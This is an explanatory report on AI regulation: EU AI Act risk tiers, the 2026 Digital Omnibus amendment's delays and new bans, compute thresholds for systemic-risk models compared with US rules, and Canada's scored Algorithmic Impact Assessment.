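| Rejects the lowest-ranked applicants without review | High-risk | The use is still on the list, and the Act has no stricter tier short of a ban |

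Annex III lists software that analyses and filters job applications, so even the first version is a listed use. The company can claim the exemption for preparatory tasks if the summaries only restate facts, such as qualifications and dates. It must then document its reasons and register the system. It may also have to mark the summaries as AI-generated under Article 50.

A system can easily fall outside this exemption. A summary that describes an applicant as a "strong communicator" evaluates that person, which is probably profiling. Even a plain summary can affect the result by leaving something out. If recruiters stop reading the original applications, the summaries may materially influence who gets an interview, even though the software has not changed.

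The ranking feature moves the software into the high-risk tier. The company would have to complete a conformity assessment before supplying the new version, even if a recruiter still read every application and made every decision. An employer could also create a high-risk system by telling a general chatbot to rank the applicants, and might then become its provider under Article 25. But if the chatbot's maker had never ruled out such uses, the Commission's draft suggests that the chatbot was already high-risk and its maker was responsible.

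Automatic rejection removes the person who might have caught a mistake, but the system stays in the same tier. If the first assessment assumed that a recruiter would review the rankings, dropping that review is likely to be a substantial modification, and the company would need a new assessment. The Act requires effective human oversight but does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Data-protection law sets a stronger limit by restricting decisions that significantly affect people when no human is involved. The software would move into the prohibited group only if the company added a banned practice. Reading applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably be one.

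The software therefore changes tier when it begins to rank people. The risk may grow later, when nobody checks the rankings, and the company has to manage that extra risk under the high-risk rules.

### How the Commission can change the tiers

The Commission can redraw parts of the boundary through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments. Either body can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, and either can withdraw the power altogether. The Commission has four ways to change the high-risk tier:

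| Change | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|
| Add or modify a listed use, Article 7(1) | The use is in one of the eight areas, and its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
| Remove a listed use, Article 7(3) | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removal does not lower overall protection under EU law |
| Add or modify an exemption condition, Article 6(6) | There is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk |
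| Delete an exemption condition, Article 6(7) | There is concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain protection |

Under Article 6(8), no change to the exemption may lower the overall protection that the Act provides. The Commission may widen the exemption if the evidence supports it, but must narrow it if the evidence shows a need.

The Commission judges the risk of a listed use by looking at how widely people use the system, how much it does without human control, and whether it has already caused harm. It also considers whether those affected can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, and whether anyone can reverse the result. It takes into account the system's benefits and the protections in other laws as well.

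The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. AI companions for teenagers, for example, are not in any of these areas, so the Commission could not put them in the high-risk tier by delegated act, however strong the evidence of harm. That would need new legislation, and the original Act took about three years.

Article 112 is meant to keep the tiers up to date. Every year the Commission must consider whether Annex III and the list of prohibited practices need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to widen the eight areas or extend the transparency duties. A review of the whole Act follows by August 2029 and then every four years. These reviews make it harder to overlook an outdated list, but the Commission can complete a review without changing anything.

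### What the bar on lowering protection can prevent

The two conditions for removing a listed use are the Act's main defence against a gradual loosening of the list, and they would stop some removals. Suppose banks had used AI credit scoring for five years with few complaints and asked the Commission to take it out of Annex III. The clean record would count in their favour. But even if people had got used to the system, borrowers would still depend on their scores, could rarely opt out and would have less power than the bank. If the Commission applied its criteria properly, it could not remove credit scoring on the lack of complaints alone.

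The condition about overall protection limits removals less than it seems to. Because it concerns only "overall" protection, the Commission could argue that stricter rules in one area make up for a removal in another, even if the stricter rules protect different people. American nuclear regulators limit such offsetting more tightly. The Act also sets no unit or fixed starting date for measuring protection, so several removals could each look neutral but together leave people worse off.

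The two safeguards are also worded differently. A change to the exemption must preserve the protection that the Act itself provides, while a removal from Annex III only has to preserve protection under EU law as a whole. The Commission could therefore defend removing credit scoring by pointing to consumer-credit and data-protection law. It might be right, since overlapping rules can be wasteful, but those laws do not impose the same duties to test a system and keep logs. Removal under Article 7(3) also does not require the "concrete and reliable evidence" that a change to the exemption needs.

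If the Commission got this wrong, Parliament or the Council could object, and someone might be able to challenge the decision in the EU courts. The courts usually give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical judgements, so a challenge would be difficult unless the reasoning was plainly bad. The condition would probably stop the Commission from removing a use without a good explanation, but it is much less likely to stop a removal backed by a long and plausible report.

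More basically, the condition binds only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can loosen the Act through ordinary legislation without meeting either test. They did so in July 2026, when they postponed the high-risk duties. The condition could not prevent this, because it protects only the list in Annex III, which did not change.

### Do fixed categories miss the danger?

One criticism of the Act, drawn from the study of complex systems, is that it mostly classifies one system at a time, although harm can arise from how parts interact even if each part works as intended. Suppose that a job application passes through four separate tools, which sort it, translate it, summarise it and pull out key dates. Each tool might qualify for the exemption. But if each independently distorts an important fact in 3 per cent of applications, more than 11 per cent will reach the recruiter with at least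 one such error. The Act does not set a total level of risk and divide it among the tools, as aviation regulators did with possible failures.

Harm can also build up when many organisations use the same system. If five employers use different hiring systems that each reject one suitable applicant in five, and the errors are independent, about 1 suitable applicant in 3,000 will be rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same system with the same settings, it could be 1 in 5. Yet the number of users does not affect a system's tier under Article 6. The Commission considers it only when deciding whether to change the list.

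The Act partly addresses harm from combined systems. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that arises from interaction with other AI systems. A company that combines several tools for a listed purpose may become the provider of the combined system. The draft guidelines also cover complex and interconnected systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. These rules work best when one company has combined the systems. They help much less when the harm comes from different companies' systems that nobody planned to combine, because the combination has no provider whose intended purpose can be examined.

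Another objection is that companies will design their products around the boundaries. A provider could describe a ranking as a "sorting aid", or sell a summariser knowing that customers will use it to reject people. Because providers classify their own systems under the Act, they have plenty of opportunity to misclassify them deliberately, though the profiling rule and the draft's approach to advertising both make this harder. Some design changes may also leave applicants better off, such as when a company removes the ranking feature to stay out of the high-risk tier.

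Defenders of fixed categories can reply that the main alternative, estimating the actual risk of each system, is worse. Regulators would depend on figures that are hard to produce and come mostly from the provider. A company could not be sure of its duties until the estimate was finished, and regulators might treat two similar products differently. A published list gives companies legal certainty and lets other people tell which systems are high-risk. For example, a rejected job applicant can know that software for ranking candidates is high-risk without seeing its code.

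So far the Act has provided less certainty than this argument implies. The guidelines are late, and in the 2026 amendment legislators accepted that the original definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply. Better drafting can solve these problems, but the problem of combined systems is harder. Fixed categories suit a use like hiring, where people already understand the main harms and can usually tell who is responsible. They suit general-purpose agents less well, because an agent's real purpose may become clear only when someone gives it a task.

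## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act: duties postponed and bans added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the first amendment to the EU AI Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, eases several smaller duties and bans two more kinds of AI system. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin.

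### Changes to the tiers, the duties and the dates

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III stayed the same, so the changes to the high-risk tier mostly concern products. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component and excluded from the tier AI in products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. They also took machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If it is late, AI in factory machines will lack the protection the Act would have given.

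The amendment relaxed several duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only take measures to support that knowledge. More medium-sized firms can now use simplified documentation. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product laws already protect people equally well, so that providers can skip the matching requirement in the AI Act. In doing this, it must not lower the Act's overall level of protection.

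The Commission had wanted to end registration for systems that claim the exemption for minor tasks. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data-protection bodies advised against this because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust. Legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the required entry. They also strengthened enforcement by letting the AI Office, a part of the Commission, inspect companies and impose daily penalties when it supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, or most systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

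The postponements matter more than any of these changes:

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-made content, for systems sold before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A national scheme for supervised testing in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

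### The missing standards

The main reason legislators gave for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and standards turn them into procedures that an engineer can follow. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and accepted, authorities presume that its system meets the matching requirement.

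In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and European Parliament Research reports that the Commission extended it to August 2025 and that they missed the new one too. Slides published by the Council of the EU give the second deadline as August 2026, but most of the standards were not ready by then either.

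In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the two bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

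Of the standards for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC had published only the one on quality management by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its entry into force to 14 October. The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still in preparation, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the expected publication date for the last of these. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each published standard against the Act, and that the presumption of compliance begins only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

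Other reasons legislators gave were that many member states had been slow to set up the system for outside assessments and the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that compliance was proving more expensive than expected.

These problems were real, but most were failures by public authorities and standards bodies. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider could have met the requirements in its own way, though with more work and less certainty. As a fallback, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but according to the European Union's official text, those were delayed too.

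The duties were delayed because not enough support was available, and the Commission originally proposed to make their start depend on that support. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and those for products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, they would have begun in December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators kept only these final dates. Under the proposal, a confirmation in January 2027, for example, would have started the duties for listed uses in July, five months earlier than they will now start.

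Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the fixed dates give businesses more certainty, though the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready. The Commission also cannot extend the delay by itself, because that would require another law.

### The new bans

The same amendment added two bans to the strictest tier. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The second ban is aimed mainly at "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Spain proposed a ban during negotiations in the Council of the EU. In comments the Council published, Belgium supported the aim but did not want a ban to delay the rest of the amendment.

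A provider breaks the law if it supplies a system for making such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material from the system without significant technical changes. Safeguards could include filters, refusal training and ways to report abuse. A person or company using the system breaks the law only if they use it to make such material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures or edits that do not make an existing image more explicit.

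This gives the prohibited tier an unusual trigger. Of two general image generators with the same purpose and abilities, one can be banned and the other allowed because only the second has good safeguards. A provider can also make a prohibited system legal again by improving its safeguards. The required level of protection can rise over time, since legislators expect safeguards to keep up with the state of the art and to be shown to work.

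Legislators acted quickly because such apps had spread widely and the harm to victims was obvious. They gave providers about four months to prepare and did not wait for a technical standard, even though the phrase "reasonable and adequate" is imprecise. This weakens the claim that companies cannot follow the Act without standards, but only somewhat, because blocking one kind of output is a much narrower task than building and documenting a full risk-management system.

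The bans show that legislators were still willing to tighten the Act when they saw a clear danger. But they do not make up for the delay, because they protect different people. A ban on fake nudes, for example, does not help a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027.

### Systems already on the market

The delay has a lasting effect because of Article 111. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the duties apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. This rule covers a whole type and model, so once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit, it can keep selling identical ones after the duties start without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The bans apply to old systems as well.

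Suppose that two firms sell almost identical programs for ranking job applicants:

| Event | High-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Firm A sells its first copy to a private employer on 30 November 2027 | None |
| Firm A sells the unchanged program to another private employer in 2029 | None |
| Firm A replaces the ranking model in 2030 | Probably all of them, including a new conformity assessment |
| Firm B sells its first copy on 3 December 2027 | All of them, before the sale |

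The applicants face the same risk from both programs, and most of them could not find out which one an employer was using. Firm A's customers also avoid the duties placed on deployers. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to both programs.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, the phrase used in Article 111. The amendment's introductory text is stricter and says the design must remain "unchanged". AI companies update their products often, so many old systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the rule gives firm A a reason to avoid major changes, including ones that would make its program safer or fairer.

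Exemptions for existing products are common in product law, and the original Act had one too. The amendment moved the cut-off later, and for products the move was larger than it looks. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, although the duties for products would have begun a year later. A medical device with high-risk AI that went on sale in March 2027 would therefore have had to comply from August 2027. Under the amendment, it is exempt until its maker redesigns it.

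For listed uses, the cut-off moved by 16 months. If providers launch 50 such systems a month, the delay adds 800 to the exempt group. If providers then significantly redesign a fifth of the still-exempt systems each year, about 260 will remain exempt after five years. Nobody has published the real numbers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Arguments over the delay

Legislators argue that starting on time would have imposed high costs for little benefit. Each provider would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and national authorities might have judged the same system differently. Some firms would have had to redo the work once the standards came out. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for credit scoring, also welcomed the delay.

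Critics of the delay have focused on the exemption for older systems in Article 111. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned in the same piece that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

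The delay also rewards firms that did not prepare. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little, while a rival that waited got 16 more months. Waiting will look sensible next time, and if enough firms wait, legislators will again hear that industry is not ready. Legislators seem to have seen this danger, since they used the amendment to tell the Commission to have guidance and other support in place in time to avoid further delays.

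In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues from the opposite side that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She says the amendment did little to fix this and only gave the EU more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return in 2027 even if every standard is ready.

There is a good case for some delay, because rules that nobody knows how to apply protect people poorly. But that is a much weaker reason to exempt systems sold during the delay. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still required those systems to comply by a later date, as they did for systems meant for public authorities.

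### Does the delay normalise the risk?

Legislators who postpone a duty are not declaring the risk acceptable, because they still hold that the system needs checking and they set a date for it.

The amendment as a whole counts as a postponement under the test for normalisation. It lets vendors sell unassessed hiring software at a time when the original Act would have forbidden it. The delay is not a justified revision, because the grounds for it were cost and unreadiness, not evidence that the software is safer than legislators had thought. But it is not normalisation either, because the old standard is still the point of reference. The listed uses have not changed, nearly all the duties remain, and they have a fixed starting date. The systems that Article 111 exempts are closer to normalisation, because private employers may use them for years although nobody has found their risk acceptable.

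A second postponement would change this verdict if the standards were ready by then, or if its supporters argued mainly that the first delay had done no harm. That argument would be weak because the postponed duties include keeping logs, without which many wrongful rejections will never be discovered. Legislators would be making the same mistake, more permanently, if they took credit scoring off the list because banks had used it without trouble since 2026.

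A second delay because some standards were still missing would be harder to judge. It could be reasonable if it were short and covered only the requirements that depended on those standards. But repeated delays could make risk seem normal even if there were a reason for each one, as there was each time NASA waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters.

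## Training compute: a tier boundary that is a single number

The EU AI Act sorts most AI systems by their use, but general-purpose models have too many uses to be sorted this way. For these models, the Act relies mainly on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023. Legislators did not change it when they amended the Act in 2026, although the largest training runs now far exceed it.

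### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer must reserve its chips in advance, so it can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A regulator can therefore ask for safety checks before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective measure, while tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody thought to test for. A compute threshold was also supposed to affect very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few would be capable of the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

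Compute is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it usually score better on standard tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, can estimate a model's compute from its scores with an average error of a factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough to tell a large model from a small one, but not to tell whether a model near the threshold is above it. Many developers do not publish their compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

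### How to calculate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate compute from the model's design or from the chips they used. For many large language models, the first method comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

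6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, and close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. A developer with 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak, would pass 10²⁵ in about 18 days.

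The European Commission accepts a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a provider could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when it had used slightly more than 10²⁵. Providers must count fine-tuning and any private synthetic data they generate, including the data they throw away, but they don't have to count safety tests or failed experiments.

### How a model enters and leaves the EU tier

The compute figure creates only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the real condition is that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

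1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.
2. It may argue in the notification that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the tier.
3. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.
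4. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but it needs new and detailed reasons.

A provider that contests the presumption must supply the evidence, and its duties apply while it waits for an answer. It cannot get a model out of the tier by adding safeguards. The European Commission reasons that a model with good filters still poses the risk the filters are meant to control. This rule is stricter than the Act's new ban on "nudification" tools, under which adequate safeguards can make an image generator legal.

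Designation is most useful for specialised models that are dangerous despite their small size. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 is among the most advanced models of its kind, and the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences.

A less obvious weakness is that the definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with other models, and the European Commission does not take it to mean a fixed level of ability. Suppose a company trains a model in 2028 that is as good at virology as the leading model of 2025. The company could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even though it could help someone do the same harm. The baseline rises as the leading models improve, much as it does when developers judge only the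 marginal risk of a new model.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and most must also document the model. Providers in the systemic-risk tier must also test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

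The law does not say how much systemic risk is acceptable. No harmonised standards exist for these models, and European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not asked for any by October 2026. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

The Code requires providers to create further risk tiers for at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable and be based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The provider explains which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires providers to assign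 responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about the risks.

Training compute therefore determines which companies have to set capability thresholds, but each company chooses where to put its own and can loosen them later. If it does, it must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary.

### Thresholds in the United States

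American lawmakers have used a figure ten times higher:

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
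| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

President Biden issued the executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, so the order would have covered it automatically, whereas the EU can cover it only by designation.

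The two state laws also apply a revenue test. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework, so a small laboratory that rents a lot of computing power does not have to publish one. Starting in 2027, a California state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change the threshold on its own.

The model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would be in the European tier and outside both American ones. No research shows that risk begins at either threshold.

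### How capable models fall below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. Matching a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would then take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, well below the threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, has a similar effect. By the formula, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generated a trillion of those tokens, that would add about 8 × 10²³. The total is only about a quarter of the threshold, because the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with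 this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

A model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, and this compute doesn't count towards its tier. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier abilities below a threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training. The Commission's guidelines partly close these three routes by counting the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses. Run-time compute is harder to include, since a customer may decide how much to use long after the provider has classified the model. It is also becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown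 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

### How many models are above it

Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, ordinary models are increasingly crossing the threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. One of the 33 came from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher.

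*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. For the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

The Commission has few people to examine these models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit does not grow, each person will have three to nine models to cover by the end of 2028.

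### Should the EU raise the number?

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It must do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms support a lower threshold because they make a given amount of compute more dangerous, but cheaper computing brings more models above the line, which supports a higher threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Commission may not remove a use from the Act's list of high-risk uses if that would lower overall protection, but Article 51 sets no such limit on changes to the threshold.

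France asked for an update to the threshold as early as January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By that summer, France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed itself (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

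The argument for raising the threshold is that a tier for exceptional models stops working once it contains hundreds of them. Officials who must read reports on every mid-sized model have less time for the few that could do something new and dangerous. But a higher threshold would need regular updating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, and at that pace it would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

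The argument against raising the threshold to 10²⁶ is that the models removed from the tier would be no safer than before. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only two are above 10²⁶. The higher threshold would leave out GPT-4, the leading public model when negotiators chose the original number, and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral.

People have used GPT-4 since 2023 without a catastrophe, which supporters of a higher threshold could cite in its favor. This record is some evidence that GPT-4 is safe, though only weak evidence about rare disasters. It is much weaker evidence about new models, which would be the main beneficiaries of a higher threshold, because a model trained with the same compute today would probably be far more capable.

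Better evidence would come from testing recent models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising the threshold would be a justified revision if independent testers found that these models gave little real help with weapons or cyberattacks, even with plenty of compute at run time. It would be normalisation if the models had the dangerous abilities that worried legislators and the only change was that other models had overtaken them. The Commission should also compare the serious incidents that providers report for these models with those for larger ones. It would have to do so before raising the threshold, because providers released from the tier would no longer have to report incidents under these rules.

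The argument that limited staff justify a higher threshold needs separate evidence. The Commission would have to show that its officials would use the time saved to examine the leading models more closely, and that it would designate dangerous models below the new threshold. There is reason to doubt the second point. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission would need those criteria to catch a small but dangerous model.

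Legislators could instead keep 10²⁵ as the point at which providers must notify the Commission and report incidents, and apply the full duties only above a higher figure. This would probably need a new law, but the Commission would still receive information that could show whether the higher figure was a mistake.

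## Canada's impact assessment: tiers set by a scored questionnaire

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it must complete a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The total score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry stricter duties. A department that takes enough precautions gets a deduction from its score, which can move the system to a lower level.

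### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government policy, took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issues it, and the Board's secretariat maintains the questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

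The Directive applies to software that contributes to any decision that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the software is not AI or an official makes the final decision. A program that summarises applicants' files for an officer needs an assessment in Canada, whereas the EU AI Act might exempt it as preparatory. Checking whether an applicant is over 18 requires no judgement, so a program that only does this needs no assessment.

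Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, much like older systems under the EU Act. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa applications. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. The department answered that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt a new tool, but Chinook may be exempt because it was in use before April 2020.

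### How the score works

The current version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
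| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A system that earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more) has 15 per cent taken off its raw score. A system that earns fewer gets no deduction. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

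The weights can produce odd results, because questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the effect on people. A system with the worst possible scores for both decision and impact would have 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total, and would need more than 60 per cent of the remaining points to reach Level IV. Yet the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described the effects of Level IV decisions as often irreversible and perpetual. A simple program that uses little data could have such effects and still score too low for Level IV.

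Another weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, a department that does not know whether its system could cause lasting harm gets a lower risk score than one that knows it could.

### What each level requires

The Treasury Board last amended the Directive in June 2025, after its fourth review. The duties below come from the draft of that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ.

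| Duty | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that points to a published explanation | Notice that points to a published explanation |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | General account, plus reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
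| Human involvement | System may decide alone, but staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most for the people affected, because a person must make the final decision only at Level III and above. No level bans a system, so even one with the maximum score can run if the Treasury Board approves it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as social scoring.

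The draft mostly tightened the 2023 rules. Under those rules, Level I systems needed no notice, and no particular official had to approve a system at Level I or II. The review also proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff override a system. The questionnaire has also grown since an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

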